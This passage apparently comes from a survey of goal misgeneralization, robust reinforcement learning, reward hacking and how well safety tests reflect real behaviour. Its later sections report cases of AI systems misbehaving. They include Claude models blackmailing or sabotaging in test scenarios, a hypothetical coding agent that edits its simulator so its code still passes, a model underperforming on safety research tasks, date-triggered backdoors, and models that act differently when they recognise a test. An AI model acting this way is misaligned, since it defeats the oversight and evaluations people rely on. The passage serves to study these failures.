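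These sets contain numerical changes to the reward, which need not correspond to any plausible alternative goal. In the five-cell corridor with the coin in cell 0, turning a reward for reaching the coin into a reward for reaching the right-hand end requires Nature to remove a point at the coin and add one at the right-hand end. If Nature can change each state separately by that much, it can also remove the point at the coin and add nothing elsewhere, so no policy is guaranteed any reward. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) studies sets that instead limit the total change over all states. The matching penalty depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and favours agents that spread their visits widely. Limiting the total change makes the worst case less extreme, but the set still does not identify particular goals.

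### Rewards that correlate with the written one

A more targeted set contains only rewards that agree reasonably well with the written reward in familiar situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the written one in the situations a reference policy encounters, and trains the agent for the worst reward that has this correlation. The method aims to prevent reward hacking, where optimizing a flawed reward makes the agent do worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

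They show that a new policy improves on the reference policy's true return by at least:

ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − g²)

Here g is the new policy's gain on the written reward, and D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how much its visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. If ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. With the same gain but D = 5, the bound becomes 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' methods achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimized a single written reward while penalizing departures from the reference policy.

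The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set, and it covers only policies that stay within states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits. Outside them, the correlation places no limit on the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if the coin was always at the right-hand end when the reference policy ran, the correlation does not limit the true reward when the coin is on the left.

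### Why hedging does not shape the learned goal

Reward sets address specification error. If designers cannot decide whether a parcel left in the lobby counts as delivered, they can list both versions and get a policy that does acceptably under either. Ma and colleagues mention related methods that learn many possible rewards from human preferences and train for good performance in the worst cases. These methods can reduce the harm from a mistake in the reward, provided the set includes a reward close to the correct one.

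Goal misgeneralization is different because the written reward is already correct. Suppose the designers of the corridor suspect that their agent will learn to go to the right-hand end, so they add "reach the right-hand end" to ℛ, which already contains "reach the coin". If moves never fail and the coin is in cell 4, the policies "go right" and "go to the coin" both have a return of 0.81 under either reward, so training with the larger set still doesn't favor either one.

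Two policies that behave identically after every reachable history produce the same trajectories, so they earn the same return under every reward in any reward set. A network trained on the robust objective can therefore still learn either policy.

Adding the proxy can even make the result worse. When the coin is in cell 0, the two candidate rewards conflict, and the policy with the best worst-case return goes left half the time and right half the time. Its expected return on the intended objective is 0.405, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained only on the correct reward. The return is lower because the algorithm treats every candidate reward, including the proxy, as a goal the designers might want the agent to pursue.

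In levels where the candidates conflict, the correct reward by itself would penalize the proxy. Designers who can train on such levels and trust the reward there have no reason to hedge. Hedging makes sense if they doubt the reward in unusual levels.

Reward hypotheses can also come from training rather than from the designers. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the game of that name, treats goal misgeneralization as a problem of learning multiple reward hypotheses. An agent that has learned both "coin" and "right-hand end" could detect when they conflict. Both fit the original training reward equally well, so something other than that reward must determine which one to follow.

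### Could the set contain learned goals?

In all the problems above, designers choose a policy, and Nature chooses the reward or the kernel. To allow for misgeneralized goals, they would have to treat the policy itself as uncertain. Let G be the set of goals that a training process might produce, and let π_g be the policy of an agent that has learned goal g. The designers would then want to know:

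min over g ∈ G and P ∈ 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], when the agent follows π_g

The reward r is still the intended objective. The designers can no longer choose the policy directly, but they can change G by changing the training process. They could calculate the worst case in the same way.

The closest existing definition of G is the "training-compatible goal set" in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). This set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training. In the paper's CoinRun example, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

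The set is far too large for its worst case to be useful. In the corridor, training with the coin in cell 4 does not limit the rewards in states where the coin is in cell 0. The set therefore includes rewards for going left, rewards for going right, and rewards that are the same everywhere and so permit any behaviour. The worst case over all of them is the worst thing the agent could do in those states.

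Designers could narrow the set if they knew which goals were more likely. For simplicity, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random, with every goal in the set equally likely. For an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation, they show that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of suitable states the agent could keep returning to if it stayed on. When n is 9, this is at least 90% of the goals. The result also requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it cannot return to any state from training.

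*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) singles out the assumption that all training-compatible rewards are equally likely, and notes that this assumption is harder to state when there are infinitely many rewards. Experiments also count against it, since the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues and of Brown and Young consistently preferred to pursue some features of a goal over others. Such regularities could eventually help designers assign probabilities to goals, but so far they come from small mazes and differ between experiments.

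Designers might instead try to infer the goal from the trained agent's behaviour. This requires a model of how goals lead to actions, for example that the agent always acts optimally, or that it usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very small error in this model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They mainly studied inferring human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any policy in a Markov decision process. They also assume that every state is reachable, which is more favourable than the situation designers face here.

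Even a perfect model of behaviour can leave the goal undetermined once the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate note that two standard models cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same average for every action under the training kernel. Suppose that pushing a door leads to a corridor or a stairwell with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, while another gives 2 for the corridor and 0 for the stairwell, so both average 1. If the door later leads to the corridor 90% of the time, the average is still 1 under the first but rises to 1.8 under the second. An agent that could get 1.4 by doing something else would leave the door alone under both reward functions during training, but after the change it would push the door under the second.

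To define a useful set of learned goals, designers would need to know which goals their network tends to learn in training, how it acts on them, and which new states it may encounter. Without this knowledge, they have to consider every policy that matches the agent's behaviour so far. Those policies can do anything in states the agent has not yet visited, so a guarantee that covers all of them has to limit the available actions or their effects.

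## Does greater capability make a wrong goal more harmful?

Greater capability makes a wrong goal more harmful if achieving the goal does more damage than failing at it. Capability matters little for the parcel robot that heads for an empty desk, because nobody gets a parcel whether the robot arrives or gets stuck on the way. But some goals do damage only when an agent is good enough to achieve them. A capable agent may also find actions that the designers left out of their model, or change its surroundings until the dynamics no longer match the ones they checked. However, a more capable model may better understand what its designers want, and some recent training results support that hope.

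### Better planning towards the wrong goal

An agent that plans must predict the results of its actions and judge how good those results are. PlaNet, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses, learns a transition model for the first and a reward model for the second. At every step it considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards along the way. The transition model is the agent's estimate of the kernel.

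A more accurate transition model normally makes a model-based agent more competent in new situations. But Ngo and colleagues argue that if the agent's reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Suppose the parcel robot has learned to value reaching the east end quickly, and one way to do so is to wedge open a fire door. Its reward model gives this plan 10 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The designers would value a wedged fire door at −10. If the robot completes the plan with probability 0.3, the expected value to the designers is −3. If a better transition model raises the probability to 0.95, the expected value falls to −9.5, even though the robot's goal hasn't changed.

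The improvement can also change which plan the robot chooses. Suppose a slower route is worth 5 to both the robot and the designers. At a success probability of 0.3, the fire door is worth only 3 to the robot, so it takes the slower route and the designers get 5. Above 0.5, the robot switches to the fire door, and at 0.95 the designers get −9.5. Anyone who tested the robot at a success probability below 0.5 would have seen it behave well every time.

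Robust training can raise the same probability because it teaches the robot to complete its plans on wet floors as well as dry ones. Designers could rely on a robust constraint to limit the damage only if the constraint counted wedged fire doors and the true kernel was in 𝒫.

PlaNet's separate models make the argument easy to follow, but many agents are a single network with no explicit planner. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan towards their own goals.

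### Sudden drops in the true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens when an agent with a flawed reward becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on these rewards, then scored them on the true ones. The largest networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

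In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some size. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for a higher average speed across all the cars instead of a shorter average journey time. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

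Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, it scored about the same on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that put too little weight on smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Greater capability did not always hurt. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, because the same skills happened to increase both rewards.

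All nine rewards were wrong, so the experiments concern specification error. They are still relevant to misgeneralized goals because in both cases an agent skilfully pursues something its designers do not want. The experiments cannot show whether a larger network trained on a correct reward would be more or less likely to learn a proxy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward learned from human preferences as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose the feature is flattery and the two have equal weight. A plain answer with acceptability 0.9 and no flattery gets a reward of 0.45, while a flattering answer with acceptability 0.5 and the full feature gets 0.75. Stronger optimization then produces more flattering answers and fewer acceptable ones. In the paper's own example, training lowers the true acceptance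 rate even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that leaves training with its own value function, which resembles the human one but may differ from it. The model can therefore represent a misgeneralized goal as well as a flawed reward. A number k measures the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 the agent has no influence on which outcome occurs, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes the agent values most.

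In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The human values of the four possible settings are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. One of the optimizers they describe multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e^(k·g), where g is the agent's value for it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, this gives:

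| Optimizing power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At low power, the agent's mistake about one setting hardly matters. But Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value permits a proxy that leads to the worst outcome as k grows without limit. With ten switches, the agent would have to agree with humans on all 1,024 settings to rule this out. Humans can tolerate more errors if they consider some outcomes perfect.

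The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training produces them. A network that is wrong about one setting in a thousand may be wrong about one where the error is harmless.

### When a bad outcome is catastrophic

Regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to measure misgeneralization, does not distinguish an agent that fails to help from one that destroys something. If the best possible robot would create 10 units of value, a robot that creates none has a regret of 10, even if the people in the building were already doing well without it.

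Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with two other reference points. The baseline value V∅ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designers want. Formally, that sequence comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program, among those independent of the designers' preferences. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if:

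V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

When the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, η measures how much of the difference the agent has eliminated. A robot that knocks over a vase performs only slightly below the baseline, so its performance is catastrophic only for a very small η.

In a 48-by-48 grid where people have already moved the state close to a good location and continue to improve it, the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting state and 3.7 from further human effort. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the expected return to 7 has removed about a tenth of the difference between the two values, while one that lowers it to 1 has removed 87%.

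Marklund and colleagues give a more intuitive example from the building game Minecraft. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. Two very simple distributions over game worlds are random blocks everywhere and empty air everywhere, and either would mean losing the city. But neither is the worst possible world, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues want to separate the damage done by an indifferent agent from the damage a malicious one could do. Cross and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the unqualified term "catastrophic" for the worst possible value.

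By this standard, most of the misgeneralizing agents in mazes and video games were not catastrophic. A mouse that runs to an empty corner leaves the maze as it was. The parcel robot at the empty desk is useless, but the office runs about as well as it did before the robot arrived. Performance can fall far below the baseline only if there is something valuable to lose and the agent can affect it.

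### Actions and states missing from the model

In Grand-Clément's definition, all the transition kernels in an uncertainty set share one fixed list of states and actions. The worst case for an action outside that list is therefore undefined, however large the uncertainty set is.

The guarantee assumes that the list is complete, which becomes harder to defend as agents improve. An unskilled agent is unlikely to find a useful action that its designers overlooked. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. The plane survived without having to shoot, and the agents received a high reward for doing nothing.

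A model can also list an action but describe it too coarsely. Suppose a model of a programming agent includes the action "edit the code", with probabilities estimated from the edits of an earlier agent, which mostly fixed small bugs. A more capable agent can use the same action to rewrite a safety check, but the model's probabilities still describe what the earlier agent did.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical programming agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Small outages become less frequent, but the risk of a large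 blackout rises. An agent that took random actions could hardly do this, because it would struggle to write a change that anyone would accept.

Designers could forbid these particular edits once they had thought of them. The difficulty, as Marklund and colleagues see it, is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They express this as a minimum on the information that a safe reward must contain about what the designers want:

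bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(V†, v)

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. V† is the lowest value that counts as safe, and v is slightly above the value of optimizing a reward unrelated to human preferences. KL(V†, v) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V† and v.

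With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or only about 290 kilobytes. The argument that no designer could supply enough information therefore depends on much more extreme numbers. For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable.

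The bound also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. If a trained model can infer from a few examples that people dislike all kinds of blackouts, it may need far less information than the theorem requires. The theorem also concerns an agent that fully optimizes a fixed reward when deployed. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to networks that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, as they do with most systems today.

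They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: for any positive amount of information, some reward makes an agent of limited capability better than the designers' starting point. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to an earlier one or stopping training early. Both methods also limit how useful the agent can become.

### When the dynamics depend on the policy

An agent can also change the kernel without taking any unlisted action. Suppose the parcel robot always stops for people. In its first week, staff step in front of it on 1% of trips. Once they learn that it always stops, they no longer look, and they step in front of it on 20% of trips. If the designers built 𝒫 as an L1 set of radius 0.1 around the first week's data, it allows a probability of at most 6%, so the robot's own good behaviour has moved the true kernel outside 𝒫.

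Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced a framework for such problems in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The states and actions stay fixed, but the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the deployed policy and are written P_π and r_π. Their examples include recommender systems that change how people use a platform and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) contrasts this with most work on changing environments, which assumes the changes are limited in size and do not depend on the policy.

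A robust guarantee can still hold when the dynamics depend on the policy. The robust problem evaluates each policy π against the worst kernel in 𝒫 for that policy, so the guarantee covers P_π, the kernel that π produces, as long as P_π is in 𝒫. The guarantee fails when the deployed policy produces a kernel outside 𝒫.

Designers could try to make the set large enough to cover the effects of any policy. Mandal and colleagues assume that the kernel changes by at most a constant ε_p times the change in the discounted frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. These frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so those of two policies differ by at most √2/(1 − γ), or about 14 when γ = 0.9. For that γ, the set would need to contain every kernel within about 14·ε_p of an observed one.

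This is manageable if ε_p is small, as it might be for a robot that people slowly get used to. But a capable agent may be able to change a lot with one action. The grid agent acts as before almost all the time, but its one edit to a threshold changes how the equipment responds to every later surge. An ε_p large enough to cover this change would make the set include nearly every kernel. The designers could instead add the threshold to the state, making the edit an ordinary transition, but only if they had foreseen that the agent might change the threshold.

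Mandal and colleagues distinguish between stable and optimal policies. A stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces, so retraining gives no reason to change it. An optimal policy gets the highest reward when its own influence on the environment is taken into account. Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b.

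Always choosing b is stable, because both actions then give a reward of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, an agent that chooses action a 25% of the time receives 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, an average of 0.525. Choosing a lowers the reward on those steps but raises it on the others. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this field found only stable policies, which are generally suboptimal.

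An agent that accounts for its own influence is better if its reward is correct, but if it pursues a proxy, the same skill lets it reshape its environment to suit the proxy. For example, a recommender that learns to maximize clicks may take people's tastes as given, while a more capable one may learn that it can get more clicks by changing them.

An agent can also change what its designers see. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that researchers trained from human feedback to grasp a ball. Human judges rewarded it for only appearing to grasp the ball, which it learned to do by placing itself between the ball and the camera. If a cost were measured through a camera like this, the measured cost could stay within budget while the true cost exceeded it.

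### Does alignment generalize as well as capability?

An agent that keeps learning may become more skilful without its goal becoming any more accurate, because acting in the world exposes many mistakes of skill. If the parcel robot slides past the desk it was heading for, it has missed its target and can learn to brake earlier next time. But if it was heading for the wrong desk and stops exactly there, it can learn of the mistake only from a correct reward or a person.

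On the other hand, a capable model may already understand the intended goal. A maze agent starts training knowing nothing about cheese, but a large language model has already learned from a lot of text about what people value, so further training may only have to direct it towards a concept it already has. For example, most of the larger Qwen2.5 models that Mishra and colleagues trained kept solving problems when a shortcut would have earned the same reward. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document adapted from one written for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as fairly well aligned.

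The best evidence for this side comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional scenarios where Claude, Anthropic's language model, could pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which had been sufficient until people began using the models' capabilities in a new way, as agents with tools.

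Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples, totalling 85 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues then achieved the same improvement with just 3 million tokens of very different data, conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma but never faced one itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts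 had little in common with the test.

The same work found that alignment training on scenarios like the test lowered the measured misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally safe.

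In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence what a model learns from its alignment examples. The result also confirms that the examples alone did not determine the values, much as the rewards in CoinRun did not determine whether the agent would go for the coin.

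None of these results shows whether alignment keeps up as models become more capable. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two existing models and compared kinds of training data rather than levels of capability. To find out, researchers would have to give the same alignment training to models of increasing capability and test each one in situations that only its new abilities make possible.

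## What if a policy behaves well only when it is tested?

Testing a more capable model is informative only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. Suppose inspectors switch on a yellow beacon in the corridor whenever they check the parcel robot. The robot slows down near people when the beacon is on, but takes corners at full speed when it is off. The inspectors will see a careful robot however many times they check.

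Here, a policy is deceptive if it acts well when it appears to be under test or observation and badly in otherwise similar situations, whether or not it intends to deceive. The cue is the sign it responds to, such as the beacon. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards, presumably without any plan. Ngo and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for a narrower case, in which a policy earns high reward mainly because this serves some other goal, for example by making people more likely to deploy it.

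Ordinary goal misgeneralization does not depend on the policy detecting a test. The CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin whether or not it is being tested, so designers who think of moving the coin will discover the problem. A deceptive agent would go to the coin in every level that looked like a test and to the end wall in the rest. Regret-based training would not correct this, because the agent's regret is zero in any level it recognises as training, wherever the adversary puts the coin.

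Ngo and colleagues hypothesize that training could leave such a policy in place in future systems. If an agent with a wrong goal plans only for the next reward, it will act on that goal during training, and training will change the goal. An agent that plans further ahead and knows enough about its own training may take the rewarded actions throughout, so training has nothing to correct. In an experiment they cite, researchers deliberately taught large language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the calendar date as the cue, and this behaviour often survived later safety training. The result shows that such a policy can persist once somebody has built it, but not that ordinary training produces one.

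### Checking every history and sampling some

Designers can show that a policy meets a constraint by calculating its cost from the policy itself or by running it many times and counting violations.

Suppose the designers' model includes the beacon. The robot causes 0.01 expected collisions per trip with the beacon on and 0.40 with it off. If the beacon is on with probability q, the expected cost is:

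0.01·q + 0.40·(1 − q)

This stays within a budget of 0.05 only if q is at least about 0.9. If 𝒫 contains a kernel under which the beacon is always off, the worst case is 0.40 and the robot fails. The calculation uses the action the policy would take after each possible history, not the robot's reasons for speeding. It therefore includes trips with the beacon off, even though inspectors do the calculation.

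Exact verification weights the bad branch by its probability under each kernel in 𝒫. If the beacon is off in at most 1% of trips under every kernel, the worst-case cost is about 0.014, and the robot passes. That verdict is correct for an average cost if the 1% bound is correct.

A computer can do this calculation for a small robot whose policy is a table, but the number of possible histories makes it much harder for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so a proof would have to cover enormous groups of inputs at once. Ngo and colleagues regard current neural networks as black boxes that nobody can formally verify this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and describes the company's tests as proxies.

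Sampling is much cheaper. If each run has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A policy with no violations in 3,000 test runs could still have a violation rate as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a fleet of robots making a million trips a year would have about 1,000 violations. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

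The limit applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. If the beacon was on in all 3,000 runs, they provide no evidence about trips with it off. If inspectors forgot to switch it on in 1% of the runs, they have 30 relevant trips, and zero violations in 30 trips limits the violation rate with the beacon off only to about 9.5%.

More realistic tests can narrow this gap. Suppose each run is one prompt and one response, and for any rule for spotting test prompts, the share of test prompts it flags exceeds the share of real prompts it flags by at most δ. The same policy's violation rates in testing and deployment can then differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.02, the 3,000 clean runs limit the deployment rate to about 2.1%. The designers can use this limit without knowing what the cue is, but they need to know δ, which depends on everything a model might notice.

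OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task to search for misbehaviour. They can find failures too rare to appear in a random sample. But an unsuccessful search doesn't produce a percentage like the one above, and the model may recognise that the audit, too, is a test.

### Why more kernels do not supply a missing cue

Now suppose the designers' model leaves out the beacon. They have recorded how the robot acts only during inspections, so they calculate its cost from the behaviour it shows with the beacon on. Its expected collisions per trip are:

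| Floor | Beacon on | Beacon off |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Wet | 0.04 | 0.60 |

With only the dry floor in 𝒫, the calculated worst case is 0.01 collisions per trip. Adding the wet floor raises it to 0.04, still within the budget of 0.05. The robot then goes into service on a dry floor with the beacon off and causes 0.40 collisions per trip, even though 𝒫 included the dry floor from the start. The designers could add ice, loose carpet and every other surface to 𝒫, but they would still be calculating the worst case for a robot that sees a beacon.

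An uncertainty set extreme enough to cover the damage, such as one that includes transition kernels under which braking acts like accelerating, would also rule out a robot that always brakes for people.

Designers who know about the beacon can add it to the state, and a small uncertainty set is then enough. But for language models, the cue may be hard to find. OpenAI lists cues such as inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. It adds that a newer model may easily recognise a test environment that looked realistic to the previous generation.

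A policy can also behave differently in response to a cue that has nothing to do with testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report on a model that completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks described as safety research and about 16% in otherwise matched tasks described as capabilities research. Marcus Williams, a researcher quoted in the post, sees no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and suggests that it found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse. Whatever the explanation, tests that described the tasks only as capabilities research would have overestimated the model's performance on safety research.

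### Can models recognise tests?

Current language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often.

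*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and more varied transcripts. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. A score of 0.89 means there is an 89% chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. This implies that some cut-off would flag tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real transcripts, so a limit based on δ would be almost useless for transcripts like these.

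The measurement also has problems. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them, mostly because of that model's style. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could leave another model scoring near chance. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

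Smaller models may rely on little more than wording to judge whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) traces their judgements to a few telltale phrases, and finds that models reason more about context and have memorised more benchmarks as they approach 12 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes the ability to recognise tests mainly to training in following instructions rather than to size. It treats the effect of this ability on safety-relevant behaviour as a separate question.

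Models have also started to write that they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. They suggest that thinking about how a task is graded may be a good way to earn reward. If so, further capability training could strengthen the habit without anybody intending it. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

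### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training models to reason about a rule against covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

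Some of this improvement may have depended on the models noticing the tests. The training made them mention more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Recognising a test therefore made the models behave better, which makes the test results too reassuring.

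Models can also behave worse when they are tested. In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, but they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

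The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate.

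Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Qi and colleagues trained in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would agree to such requests if it was told in the prompt that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This is the reverse of a deceptive policy, because the model acts worse when it appears to be tested. A constraint established in one condition would still not carry over to the other.

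Some researchers doubt that such experiments reveal much about models in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", partly because the models might have been matching patterns in artificial prompts rather than pursuing a goal. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it and the studies that found evidence for it could not rule out that the models had memorised the relevant facts. This second rating depended on how strictly they scored the studies. The *EvalDetectBench* results have since made it hard to dispute that models can recognise tests.

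Their doubts about artificial settings are harder to answer, because a model that lies in a contrived story may just be continuing the story. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that "evaluation awareness" is probably a collection of partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks. In September 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin harmful scheming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations, and the model did not show in any of those cases that it knew it was in real use.

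The sceptics have a good case against inferring a hidden, stable goal from these experiments. But if a model lies because a scenario looks contrived, as they suggest, then its good behaviour in contrived scenarios is poor evidence of how it will behave in real ones. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from behaviour.

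### When training lowers only the measured cost

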